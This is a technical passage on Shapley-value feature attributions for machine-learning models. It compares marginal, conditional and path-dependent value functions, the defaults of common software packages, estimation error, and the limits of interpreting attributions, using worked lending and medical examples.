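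*Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017), which introduced TreeSHAP, set out to estimate the conditional expectation. Its method is now TreeSHAP's path-dependent mode. As *QuadraSHAP* (2026) defines this mode, the program sends the case down the tree and follows the case's own branch at each split on a present feature. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training examples that took it.

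These shares take account of the splits higher up in the tree, but not of present features that the tree tests further down. For the bank's ten applicants, one tree can split on income first and then on balance, and another can use the opposite order, with both returning the right score for everyone. If only the balance is present and the tree splits on income first, the program gives each side half the weight because half of all applicants have a high income, even though four in five applicants with a high balance do. The value is therefore $(40 + 80)/2 = 60$ instead of 72.

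| Method | Value of income alone | Value of balance alone | Income's Shapley value | Balance's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 76 | 72 | 17 | 13 |
| Marginal | 70 | 60 | 20 | 10 |
| Path-dependent, income asked first | 76 | 60 | 23 | 7 |
| Path-dependent, balance asked first | 70 | 72 | 14 | 16 |

The path-dependent mode gives the feature at the top of the tree its conditional value and the other feature its marginal value. Income's resulting Shapley values, 23 and 14, both lie outside the range from 17 to 20, so they aren't a compromise between the two targets. More data wouldn't help, since ten million applicants in the same proportions would give the same four rows.

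*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) proves in general that path-dependent values estimate neither the marginal nor the conditional function, even with very large datasets. It also constructs two trees that compute the same function but for which these values rank different features as most important on a sizeable share of the data. This matters to American lenders, who must tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision. Two banks whose models give every applicant the same score could report different factors because their trees apply the same splits in a different order.

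The path-dependent mode also doesn't do what people want the conditional function to do. In Example 1, a tree that predicts the score from income alone never splits on rent, so this mode gives rent zero instead of 1.2.

The interventional mode computes the marginal function exactly for a given set of background data, which serves as the reference distribution. Because Shapley values are additive, the program can handle one tree and one reference input at a time, an approach that *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) derives step by step. Suppose a mixed input ends up in a certain leaf only if $a$ particular features come from the case and $b$ others come from the reference. If the leaf returns $\nu$, each of the $a$ features gets

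$$\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}\,\nu \quad\text{and each of the } b \text{ features gets}\quad -\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}\,\nu .$$

For example, applicants with a high income and a low balance score 60. If the reference applicant is low on both, a mixed input reaches that leaf only when it combines the case's income with the reference's balance, so income gets 30 and balance gets −30. Over all four leaves, income gets 40 and balance gets 20, which are the baseline Shapley values and don't depend on the order of the questions.

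The usual reason for preferring the path-dependent mode is speed. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) calls this mode the most widely used in practice for that reason, despite its inconsistency. Newer algorithms for the interventional mode have weakened the argument. The original interventional algorithm compares every case with every background row, so 10,000 cases and 1,000 rows require ten million comparisons. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) describes algorithms that process the two sets separately, so computation grows with the sum of their sizes, 11,000, instead of the product. *WOODELF-HD* (2026) extends one of these algorithms to deeper trees.

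### What the packages compute by default

In the Python package shap, TreeExplainer's default mode is "auto", which its documentation defines as interventional if the user supplies background data and path-dependent otherwise. Version 0.47.0, released in March 2025 according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), introduced this setting. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, writes that recent releases default to the marginal function, but this is true only for users who pass background data.

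Defaults vary by package. The tree explainer in shapiq is path-dependent by default. The R package kernelshap from ModelOriented draws its own background sample if the user doesn't provide one.

| Software | Value function behind the numbers |
|---|---|
| shap's TreeExplainer, with background data | Marginal |
| shap's TreeExplainer, without background data | Path-dependent |
| shapiq's TreeExplainer | Path-dependent |
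| kernelshap for R, without background data | Marginal, from up to 200 of the rows to be explained |
| shapr | Conditional, with a choice of estimators |

Two analysts can therefore run the same version of shap on the same model and both report "SHAP values" based on different value functions, because one supplied background data and the other did not. The choice of model output can also determine the value function. In shap, explaining a tree model's probability requires the interventional mode, so someone who switches from log-odds to probabilities may change the value function as well as the output.

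### Estimating a conditional expectation

Exact matches are rare when features are continuous, so every estimator of the conditional function must assume something about how the absent features depend on the present ones.

The Gaussian method of Aas and colleagues assumes that all features follow a joint normal distribution. If $\mu$ is the vector of averages and $\Sigma$ the matrix of covariances, the absent features then have the conditional mean

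$$\mu_{\bar S} + \Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S - \mu_S).$$

In Example 1, an applicant with a rent of 1 has an expected income of 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The program draws incomes from this distribution and averages the model's outputs. The Gaussian assumption is correct here, so the average approaches the true value of 2.4. But if applicants with high rents had either very high or very low incomes, the correlation could be zero, and the Gaussian method would not capture any of the dependence.

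A Gaussian copula relaxes part of the normality assumption. It converts each feature's ranks into normal scores, models the correlations between these scores, and converts draws from that model back to the original scale. It can therefore handle skewed features such as income, but it still assumes that the dependence between features is Gaussian.

The empirical method samples from the training data and gives more weight to people who resemble the case on the present features. As Olsen and colleagues describe it, the method measures resemblance with a distance that accounts for the features' scales and correlations, then converts that distance into a weight using a bell-shaped curve. A narrow curve leaves few people to average over, especially when many features are present. If the curve is very wide, everyone gets about the same weight, which gives the marginal function.

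Generative methods learn the conditional distribution with a more flexible model, such as a neural network that can fill in any missing part of an input. Regression methods train a model to predict the explained model's output from the features in $S$ alone, without estimating the conditional distribution. This works because the prediction with the smallest squared error is the conditional expectation. In the bank's data, a regression of the score on income gives 76 for high earners. With 14 features, fitting a separate regression for every coalition except the empty and full ones requires 16,382 models. A single model can replace them if it also receives a list of which features are absent.

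Olsen and colleagues compared these approaches on real datasets and on simulated data in which they varied the strength of the dependence, the amount of training data and the complexity of the explained model. Methods that assume a distribution were usually the most accurate when the assumption was correct or nearly so. When the distribution is unknown, as it usually is, they recommend generative methods or a regression model similar in form to the explained model. Regressions take longer to train than sampling methods but then explain each case faster.

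### Using a foundation model for the regressions

TabPFN is a neural network for tabular data, trained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. It can make predictions for a new dataset without further training, which removes most of the training time. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* used it for the separate regressions.

In simulations with eight normally distributed features, TabPFN was the most accurate regression method, but the methods that correctly assumed a normal distribution did better. The study also repeated the real-data experiments of Olsen and colleagues with the same data, splits and explained models. The true Shapley values are unknown for these data, so the study measured the mean squared difference between each coalition's estimated value and the model's output. The table shows the lowest error for each kind of method, with TabPFN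 fitted separately for each coalition.

| Dataset | Features | Average correlation | Assuming independence | Best other method | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, continuous features | 7 | 0.89 | 8.68 | 1.17 | 1.14 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.35 | 0.196 | 0.126 | 0.125 |
| Wine | 11 | 0.20 | 0.145 | 0.071 | 0.129 |
| Census income | 14 | 0.06 | 0.041 | 0.026 | 0.029 |

The correlation figures are average absolute correlations between pairs of continuous features, so the low figure for the census data excludes categorical features such as marital status and occupation.

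On a version of the abalone data with sex added, TabPFN took about 4 minutes, compared with 12 hours for the best earlier method, and was slightly more accurate. On the census data it took three days, compared with 35 for tree-based regression. TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the older methods on ordinary processors, so the times aren't directly comparable, but the difference is large enough to matter.

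The study describes TabPFN as slightly worse than tree-based regression when the explained model is not smooth. That is accurate for the census data but understates the gap for the wine data, where TabPFN's error is almost twice that of the best random-forest regression. The explained model for wine quality was itself a random forest, whose output jumps at each split.

The single-model shortcut also failed in its simplest form, in which the researchers gave TabPFN the complete data as context and marked the absent features as missing. The error of version 2.5 on the continuous abalone data rose above 5. TabPFN's training data probably contained few tables with whole columns missing.

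Part of the error in the table is unavoidable spread, which is the same for every method. Only the rest measures the distance from the true conditional value. On the wine data, some versions of TabPFN had an error of 0.145, the same as the method that assumes independence. Their estimates were therefore as far from the conditional function, on average, as the marginal function is. Using them instead of the marginal values would not have improved accuracy, and would have lost the guarantee that features the model does not use get zero.

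### Why the conditional function is harder to compute

Even if the distribution is known exactly, the conditional function can take far more computation than the marginal one. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that, when the distribution is a dataset, marginal and baseline Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time for decision trees, linear regressions and ensembles that add up their trees' outputs. Computing conditional Shapley values for these models is NP-hard, so an efficient method for all such cases would also solve a large class of problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient solution.

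A program can compute a marginal value by processing each row of the table separately and adding up the results. The calculation for a conditional value doesn't split by row this way, because the number of matching rows changes with the coalition. This is another reason why path-dependent TreeSHAP, which runs in polynomial time for every tree and dataset, can't be an exact conditional method.

The advantage of the marginal function disappears for other models. If the trees vote and the model returns only the winning class, even baseline values are NP-hard to compute, because the output is no longer a sum over trees. Explaining the yes-or-no label can therefore be much harder than explaining the score behind it. For neural networks, Shapley values are hard to compute under all three value functions. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, 2025) found an exception for networks with binary weights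 and activations, which become tractable if the width of their layers is fixed, but not if only the number of layers is limited.

Causal knowledge can make Shapley values easier to compute. *Beyond Shapley* (2026) considers features that are independent of each other once one root feature is known. In this setting, ordinary conditional Shapley values are intractable even for trivial models. Asymmetric ones take polynomial time for decision trees if the root is also the common cause, because the root then joins first and the remaining features are independent given its value. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact method for causal Shapley values that can take from $d$ to $2^d$ evaluations, depending on the graph.

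These results describe how computation time grows in the worst case. With ten features, a computer can go through all 1,024 coalitions, and the main difficulty is estimating the distribution.

### How much the numbers change between runs

The marginal function is easier to estimate, but the estimate still depends on the background sample. In Example 1, income's marginal value is three times the difference between 2 and the average income in the sample. The true value is 6, and the estimate has a standard error of 0.3 with 100 background rows and about 0.1 with 1,000. SHAP's documentation recommends using between 100 and 1,000 background rows.

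Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much this matters in practice. They explained the predictions of five kinds of model on four datasets, and repeated each explanation five times with different samples of 100 background rows. In their reported results, the top feature changed most often for a neural network on a dataset of 45,000 borrowers and ten features. Two runs for the same borrower ranked different features first in 43% of comparisons. On two smaller datasets, the usual top feature kept its place in 96% to 97% of runs.

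KernelSHAP could use up to 1,024 coalitions, enough to cover every coalition of ten features, so the background rows should account for nearly all of the variation on the large dataset. On the smaller datasets, retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than rerunning the explainer did.

The attributions changed little, but several features had such similar attributions that small shifts reordered them. A bank that shows applicants the numbers can therefore tolerate this variation better than one that lists only the top reasons. On the borrower data, explanations of confident predictions sometimes varied more than those of uncertain ones.

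One remedy is to replace the background sample with the centres of a few clusters, which gives almost the same result every time. But cluster centres are averages, so they can describe people who don't exist. With a single cluster in Example 2, the centre is $(1/2, 1/2)$, and model C always gets the values 1.75 and −3.75 from the first table in this section. Hwang and colleagues found the same problem on the borrower data, where explanations from cluster centres were roughly three to eight times as far from the full-background explanations as those from random rows were. Stability between runs is therefore not evidence that the program is estimating the intended quantity.

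Using more random rows reduces the variation but takes more computing time. With only 100 rows, one run of KernelSHAP on 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the spread over several runs, which multiplies the computing time further.

### Confidence intervals for conditional importance

A confidence interval would give the uncertainty without repeated runs. Gnasso derives one for the conditional function, but it covers global importance rather than the explanation of a single case. The value of a coalition $S$ is the negative of the mean squared error, over the whole population, left after predicting the model's output from the features in $S$. A feature's importance is its Shapley value in this game. Averaging over the population makes the statistics simpler, because an interval for one applicant would have to rely on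 the few people who resemble that applicant.

Gnasso tested the method on simulated datasets of 500 people. With independent features, the 95% intervals contained the true importance in 91% to 96% of the simulations. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, coverage fell to 73% for one and 68% for the other, and larger samples didn't fix the problem. Gnasso suggests reporting such features as a group or estimating the variance by resampling.

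In another simulation, which closely resembles Example 1, the model was $2x_1 + x_3$ and an unused feature $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$. The true conditional importance of $x_2$ was 1.28 and its true marginal importance was 0. The conditional method found a significant importance for $x_2$ in all 60 simulations, while the marginal method did so in 5% of them, which is the expected false positive rate. The difference between the targets was easy to detect, even though the conditional intervals for the two correlated features were too narrow and contained the true values only 77% and 70% of the time.

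### When estimation error outweighs the choice of target

A larger background sample brings a marginal estimate closer to the marginal value but does not change the gap between the marginal and conditional values. In Example 1, that gap is $1.5\rho$ for this applicant's income, where $\rho$ is the correlation between income and rent.

| Correlation | Gap between the two targets | Standard error with 100 rows | Standard error with 1,000 rows |
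|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

For income, the choice of value function matters far more than the sample at a correlation of 0.8. At 0.2, the two matter about equally with 100 rows, and at 0.05 an analyst would gain more from a larger sample than from a conditional method. Rent's marginal value, however, is exactly zero in every run, so even a weak correlation matters to someone who wants to know whether the model uses rent at all.

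The real datasets show a similar pattern. On the continuous abalone data, where the average correlation is 0.89, even a crude conditional estimator comes much closer to the conditional function than the marginal function does. Fitting a linear regression for each coalition takes less than a second and gives an error of 1.68, compared with 8.68 when the program assumes independence. On the wine data, where correlations are weaker, the same regressions have an error of 0.146, no better than assuming independence. There, estimating the conditional function is worthwhile only with an estimator that suits the model, such as random forests, which reduced the error to 0.071.

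## What can be concluded from the numbers

People can misread a correctly computed attribution. They often conclude that a feature with an attribution of zero is irrelevant, that the sign and size of an attribution show how the prediction would change if the feature changed, or that the explanation tells them more about the model than the prediction does. Whether these conclusions hold depends on the quantity the explainer approximates and on what the user already knows about the model.

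### Whether zero means irrelevant

*Null importance* separates several meanings of "irrelevant". Someone may ask whether a feature matters to a real event, such as repayment, or to the model's own score.

- The feature is functionally irrelevant if changing it never changes the model's output.
- It is statistically irrelevant if it carries no information about the outcome, either by itself (marginally) or once the other features are known (conditionally).
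- It is predictively irrelevant if the best model without it, from some chosen family of models, predicts as well as the best model with it.
- It is causally irrelevant if setting it in the world doesn't affect the outcome.

The table applies these meanings to two features from the earlier examples, with the model's score as the outcome.

| Meaning | Rent in Example 1, where the score is three times the income | $x_1$ in Example 2, model A, where $x_1$ always equals $x_2$ |
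|---|---|---|
| Functional | Irrelevant | Relevant |
| Statistical, marginal | Relevant | Relevant |
| Statistical, conditional | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Predictive | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Causal | Relevant only if rent influences income | Relevant |

The functional and conditional meanings agree for rent but not for $x_1$. *Null importance* proves that they agree when the features determine the outcome exactly, no feature can be worked out from the others, and some technical conditions hold. In Example 2, $x_1$ can be worked out exactly from $x_2$, so it adds no information even though the formula uses it.

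The marginal and conditional meanings can differ even if the features are independent. Suppose two features are separate fair coin tosses, and the outcome is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. Knowing only one toss doesn't help predict the outcome, but once one is known, the other determines it.

For each kind of explanation, some form of irrelevance guarantees a zero. The reverse doesn't hold, because a zero can also hide an effect.

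| Explanation | What guarantees a zero | What a zero can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The output doesn't respond to the feature near the case | Effects further away |
| Marginal Shapley value | The model never uses the feature | Contributions that cancel |
| Baseline Shapley value | The model never uses the feature, or the feature equals its baseline value | Contributions that cancel, or any effect of a feature at its baseline |
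| Conditional Shapley value | Learning the feature never changes the expected output, whatever else is known | Contributions that cancel |
| Causal Shapley value | Setting the feature never changes the expected output, whatever else is set | Contributions that cancel |

*Null importance* uses pictures of the handwritten digit 0 to show the problem with gradients. For the pictures that a network classified most confidently, the gradients were almost zero for every pixel, even though the pixels plainly mattered to the classification. The output had levelled off, so small changes to the pixels no longer affected it. Integrated Gradients still produced clear patterns because it also uses gradients at points away from the picture being explained.

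Positive and negative contributions can cancel, leaving even the only feature that a model uses with a Shapley value of 0. Consider another applicant in Example 1, with an income of 1 and a rent of 2.5, who scores 3. A clerk who sees only the rent expects an income of 2 and therefore a score of 6. Under the conditional function, income adds 3 when it joins first and subtracts 3 when it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0. Rent gets all 3 points, although the model does not use it. An auditor who took zero to mean "not used" and nonzero to mean "used" would be wrong about both features. The marginal values, 3 for income and 0 for rent, would correctly show which feature the model uses here.

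*Null importance* doesn't claim that cancellation is common, and when features are continuous, cancellation produces an exact zero only by coincidence. Values near zero are the more practical problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. Small values alone can't establish this, because a criterion may help in some combinations and harm in others.

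MinShap prevents cancellation by giving each feature its smallest contribution to any coalition instead of its average contribution. *Null importance* reports that a zero then means the feature adds nothing once all the others are known, provided that a feature that adds nothing to one coalition also adds nothing to any larger one. The two coin tosses break this condition. Neither toss alone helps predict the outcome, so both get zero, although together they determine it.

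### Features that are logically irrelevant

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares Shapley values with a logic-based definition of relevance. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever the other features are, and no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee. A feature is relevant if at least one abductive explanation contains it. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) notes that an irrelevant feature is also absent from every contrastive explanation, which is a minimal set of features that could change the prediction if allowed to vary.

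Shapley values can conflict with this definition. Suppose a lender charges every student 2% interest. Other borrowers pay 1% if they have collateral and 5% if they don't. The four combinations of student status and collateral are equally common, so the two features are independent and the average rate is 2.5%. The prediction to explain is the 2% rate for a student with collateral.

| Feature | Contribution when it joins first | Contribution when it joins second | Shapley value | Logically relevant? |
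|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being a student | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| Having collateral | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | No |

Being a student guarantees the 2% rate but receives zero attribution, while all the attribution goes to collateral, which makes no difference to this borrower's rate. The conditional and marginal functions give the same values because the features are independent, so switching between them wouldn't help.

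*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) warns that such values lead people to overlook important features and analyse unimportant ones, and concludes that using Shapley values for explanation is fundamentally flawed. It suggests that the calculation includes coalitions it should leave out. In the lender example, one coalition contains only collateral. Its value is an average over students and other borrowers, and collateral does affect the other borrowers' rates.

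*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers the objection that other definitions of Shapley values exist by saying that the results use well-established definitions, including Lundberg and Lee's. It adds that Shapley values don't correlate with the information from adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that alter the prediction.

These examples show that a Shapley value of zero does not mean a feature is irrelevant. They are weaker evidence against using Shapley values to divide a total, because 0 and −0.5 still divide the half-point gap as the axioms require. But a student who uses these values to learn what determines the rate, or whether the collateral was worth providing, gets the wrong answer.

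Changing the value function can also fix the conflict. Huang and Marques-Silva mention proposals to combine Shapley values with abductive explanations. For example, we can set $v(S) = 1$ if the values of the features in $S$ guarantee the prediction and $v(S) = 0$ otherwise. Being a student then gets 1 and collateral gets 0.

With this value function, a feature's score is zero exactly when the feature is logically irrelevant. Adding an irrelevant feature to a coalition never creates a guarantee, so all its contributions are zero. A relevant feature completes at least one abductive explanation, which gives it a contribution of 1. Knowing more features never removes a guarantee, so there are no negative contributions to cancel the positive ones.

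A milder change, setting $v(S)$ to the probability that the prediction stays the same, doesn't always work. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a guarantor and approves others only if they have no debts. If an applicant has both a guarantor and debts, the debts are irrelevant because the guarantor is enough for approval. But if all four combinations are equally common, the debts still get a Shapley value of −1/8, because knowing only about the debts lowers the chance of approval from 3/4 to 1/2.

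The version based on guarantees also has a drawback: it ignores how much each feature matters. If a score depends strongly on income and very slightly on rent, only the two together guarantee the exact score, so each gets 1/2. This version therefore suits yes-or-no decisions better than continuous scores.

### How the prediction would move

A feature can have a positive Shapley value even when increasing it would lower the score. This can happen even in a linear model, where the marginal Shapley value is $\beta_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$. Suppose a bank takes off 2 points for each outstanding loan and the average applicant has three loans. An applicant with one loan gets $-2 \times (1 - 3) = +4$, which is how many points they would lose by having the average number of loans. Another loan would lower their score by 2 points.

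For a linear model, a user who knows the average can still work out the slope. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this isn't possible for more flexible models. Their theorem covers explainers that are both complete and linear. A complete explainer returns numbers that add up to $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$. If a model is a sum of functions, one per feature, a linear explainer gives each feature the number it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and the marginal version of SHAP have both properties.

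The theorem concerns a user who wants to choose between two descriptions of how the model responds to a feature near the case, such as "rising" and "falling". It requires two conditions:

- The reference distribution must include some values of the feature outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about.
- The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine either behaviour near the case with many different piecewise linear shapes elsewhere. Reasonably large neural networks usually satisfy this.

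Under these conditions, no rule based on the attributions can guarantee a better result than random guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues measure the user's success by specificity and sensitivity, the chances of a correct answer when the first and the second description is true, respectively. Each is the worst case over all models that fit the description. Someone who ignores the explanation and answers "falling" with probability $p$ has a specificity of $1-p$ and a sensitivity of $p$, which add up to 1, the highest sum that any rule based on the attributions can guarantee.

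When attributions sum to the model's output minus its average output, a feature's attribution does not show whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the output. Suppose a model has one feature, spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the case is at 5. Between 4 and 6, one model returns $x - 5$ and another returns $5 - x$. Everywhere else, both return −2.5. Both models return 0 at the case and −2 on average, so the feature's attribution is +2 in both, but a small increase in the feature raises the output of the first and lowers that of the second. If both models instead return +2.5 outside that range, the attribution becomes −2, although neither model has changed near the case.

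With only one feature, the conditional and marginal functions give the same number, so this example applies to both. With several dependent features, the conditional version isn't linear in the theorem's sense, so the theorem doesn't cover it. In Example 1, rent would get 0 if its own function were the whole model, but its conditional value is 1.2. These conditional explanations are still no better at showing how the prediction would move, since changing the rent never changes the score.

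The gradient is +1 for one model and −1 for the other, so it distinguishes them, but neither slope holds for changes of more than one unit.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and explainers may do better on a trained model than on the models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied typical models and found that complete and linear explainers can fail on average too, both in theory, for randomly drawn polynomials, and in experiments on eight datasets of tables and images. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. The student borrower, for instance, needs only one more run, without the collateral, to see that the rate stays at 2%.

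### Main effects and interactions

Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, show exactly when a marginal Shapley value tracks the prediction. They write a model as a sum of a constant, a main effect for each feature, and an interaction for each larger group of features:

$$f(x) = m_0 + \sum_i m_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} m_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \dots$$

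There are many ways to do this, because one can move amounts between the parts without changing their sum. Hiabu and colleagues make the decomposition unique by defining the parts through the marginal value function. The constant $m_0 = v(\emptyset)$ is the average output. The main effect $m_i = v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)$ is how much the average output would change if everyone had the case's value for feature $i$. With two features, the interaction is whatever the constant and the main effects leave unexplained. These parts are also the worths of the simple games in the proof that the Shapley axioms have only one solution. Since that proof splits each game equally among its members, the marginal Shapley value is

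$$\phi_i = m_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j} m_{ij} + \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j<k} m_{ijk} + \dots$$

In the lender example, the constant is 2.5, the main effect of being a student is −0.5, the main effect of collateral is −1, and the interaction is +1. The interaction is positive because collateral doesn't lower a student's rate. Each feature gets half of the interaction, so being a student gets $-0.5 + 0.5 = 0$ and collateral gets $-1 + 0.5 = -0.5$. Reporting the four parts separately would have shown that being a student affects the rate, despite its attribution of 0.

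Hiabu and colleagues give a similar example for continuous features. The model is $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.3. At $(1, -0.7)$, the main effect of $x_1$ is 0.4 and its half of the interaction is −0.4, so its Shapley value is 0. If $x_1$ rises from 1 to 2, these values change as follows.

| | $x_1 = 1$ | $x_1 = 2$ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
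| Shapley value of $x_1$ | 0 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| Shapley value of $x_2$ | −1.7 | −2.4 | −0.7 |
| Model output | −1.1 | −1.5 | −0.4 |

The Shapley value of $x_1$ goes up while the prediction goes down. The Shapley value of $x_2$ also changes, although $x_2$ stays the same, because its Shapley value includes half of the interaction.

This can't happen in an additive model, which has no interactions. If $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$, the marginal Shapley value is $f_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[f_i(X_i)]$. Changing feature $i$ then changes its Shapley value and the prediction by the same amount and leaves the other Shapley values unchanged. A user can plot the values from many cases against the feature to see how the prediction would change with it. A single value is only one point on that curve, so it doesn't show whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the prediction.

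The result holds for additive models no matter how strongly the features are correlated, but only for the marginal and baseline functions. In Example 1, raising the rent by 1 raises rent's conditional value by 1.2 and lowers income's by 1.2, although the score doesn't change. Causal Shapley values can also give the wrong size for an effect. If rent influences income, moving someone to a district where the rent is 1 unit higher raises the expected score by 2.4, but rent's causal value rises by only 1.2 because the Shapley average assigns the other half to income.

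Hiabu and colleagues argue that when a model has interactions and its features are correlated, a local explanation must specify every interaction to be meaningful. This is feasible only if each interaction involves few features. Suppose a model adds up two trees, one that uses features 1 and 2 and one that uses features 3, 4 and 5. Handling each tree separately requires 10 averages instead of the 31 needed for all five features together, but a deep network can't be split up this way.

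Like the marginal function, the decomposition depends on off-data inputs, so model C in Example 2 has a main effect of 5.5 for $x_1$ and an interaction of −5.

### What an explanation adds to the prediction

An applicant who gets a score of 80 and a list of Shapley values expects to learn something from the list that the score didn't already reveal. Günther and colleagues turn this expectation into a mathematical test in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*

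Let $\mathcal{F}$ be all the models that the user considers possible. The prediction and then the explanation narrow them down:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x) = f(x)\}, \qquad \mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : g \text{ has the same explanation at } x\}.$$

The explanation is informative if, when enough other people are drawn at random from the population, it has a positive probability of ruling out at least one set of scores for them that was still possible after the prediction. Otherwise, it is uninformative.

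If the user knows that the model is linear, the gradient is informative because it and the prediction together determine the whole model. An explanation that only repeats the prediction is perfectly accurate but uninformative.

A 2025 version of the paper used a different test, which measured how well the remaining models could fit random labels. Any explanation that passes the 2025 test also passes the new one, so failing the new test is the stronger result.

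Marginal Shapley values fail the test if the user knows only that the model is some decision tree and the features are continuous. The proof relies on the fact that Shapley values depend only on the average output and the outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with the case. With continuous features, other people almost never share an exact value with the case.

This lets us change other people's scores without affecting the explanation. Suppose another applicant scores 20. We can build a new tree with a leaf around that applicant, holding 0.1% of the population, and give everyone in it 60 more points. This raises the average score by 0.06. To restore the average, we take 0.6 points from everyone in another region holding 10% of the population. If neither region contains an input that shares a value with the original case, that case's score and Shapley values stay the same.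 The same method can give any number of people any scores we like.

Günther and colleagues prove the same result for additive models whose separate functions are trees of unlimited depth. This is consistent with the good behaviour of Shapley values in additive models, where the user needed values for many cases to draw a curve. With trees of unlimited depth, the curve can jump between any two cases, so any finite number of explanations still leaves other people's scores open.

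Shapley values are informative for trees of limited depth. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves, so it can't give everyone their own leaf. Suppose the user knows that the tree has only one split. An applicant who scores 80 has a Shapley value of +30 for income and 0 for every other feature, so the split must be on income and the average score must be 50. If someone else scores 20, the two leaves return 80 and 20, and each must hold half of the population to give an average of 50. The split is therefore at the median income, and the user can predict everyone's score. The user couldn't have worked out the feature or the threshold from the two scores alone.

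Data that follow an exact rule cause another failure. In Example 2, the marginal values differ between the three models, but someone who already knows the average score learns nothing from them about any real applicant. Günther and colleagues prove a general version of this result for two features that are always equal and models that are constant on the cells of a known grid. If the data cover the whole grid, the marginal values become informative again. The conditional values in Example 2 don't help either, because they are always half the gap between the score and the average, so anyone who knows those two numbers could work them out without an explainer.

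The definition counts only what the user can rule out with certainty. A user who thinks a bank is unlikely to use a tree full of tiny, erratic leaves can still reasonably learn something from Shapley values. Even without that assumption, the user can learn the model's average output from the values, but this doesn't restrict the scores of any finite group of people. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data or debugging code. Their result matters most when someone, such as an applicant who wants to challenge a decision, needs to rely on an explanation.

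### Explanation cards

The provider of an explanation usually has full access to the model and can check what the user would otherwise have to assume. In their paper on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues propose that providers report the results of these checks with every explanation, along with instructions for reading it.

For SHAP, the check concerns stability. The provider reports a region $U$ around the case and a tolerance $\varepsilon_i$ for each feature, such that each feature's Shapley value stays within $\varepsilon_i$ of its value for the case throughout $U$. Since the Shapley values add up to the score minus a fixed average, the score can't change by more than $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_d$. If a patient has a predicted risk of 0.70 and the model's three features each have a tolerance of 0.05, everyone in the region has a predicted risk between 0.55 and 0.85.

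This makes the explanation informative even if the model could be any tree or any continuous function with outputs between 0 and 1. The region must contain some share of the population, and the tolerances must add up to less than $f(x)$ or less than $1 - f(x)$. The second requirement is weak, because for the patient with a risk of 0.70, tolerances that add up to 0.65 would satisfy it but rule out only risks below 0.05. The proof uses the Shapley values only to limit how much the score can vary, so a provider could give the same guarantee by reporting the range of scores in the region.

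Günther and colleagues illustrate the cards with a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease. A 43-year-old patient has a Shapley value of −0.22 for age. In a plot of many patients' Shapley values for age against their ages, most patients aged about 43 have values between −0.3 and −0.1, and the values rise to about zero at 53. The doctor might conclude that the model would give this patient a higher risk at 53.

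That conclusion can be false. For one patient in the study, the Shapley values for age rose with age among the 50 most similar patients, but the patient's predicted risk fell when the researchers raised the age and kept the other features fixed. A change in age can also change the Shapley values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, and the plot for age doesn't show those changes.

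The card adds the missing information in three steps:

1. It takes the 50 patients most similar to the case and uses the range of their feature values as the region. In one card, this region covers men aged 29 to 62 with a resting blood pressure between 112 and 160, along with limits on other measurements.
2. For each of these patients, it varies the age within the region, runs the model, and draws a curve of how the prediction changes. It shifts each curve so that it passes through that patient's point in the plot of Shapley values.
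3. It draws dotted lines along the highest and lowest of these curves.

The dotted lines form an error bound. When they are close together, the plot of Shapley values shows roughly how the prediction would change with age. According to the card, the doctor should not read the plot that way if the lines are far apart. The lines were close together for one patient under a model built from shallow trees, but very far apart for a patient under a random forest with trees of unlimited depth.

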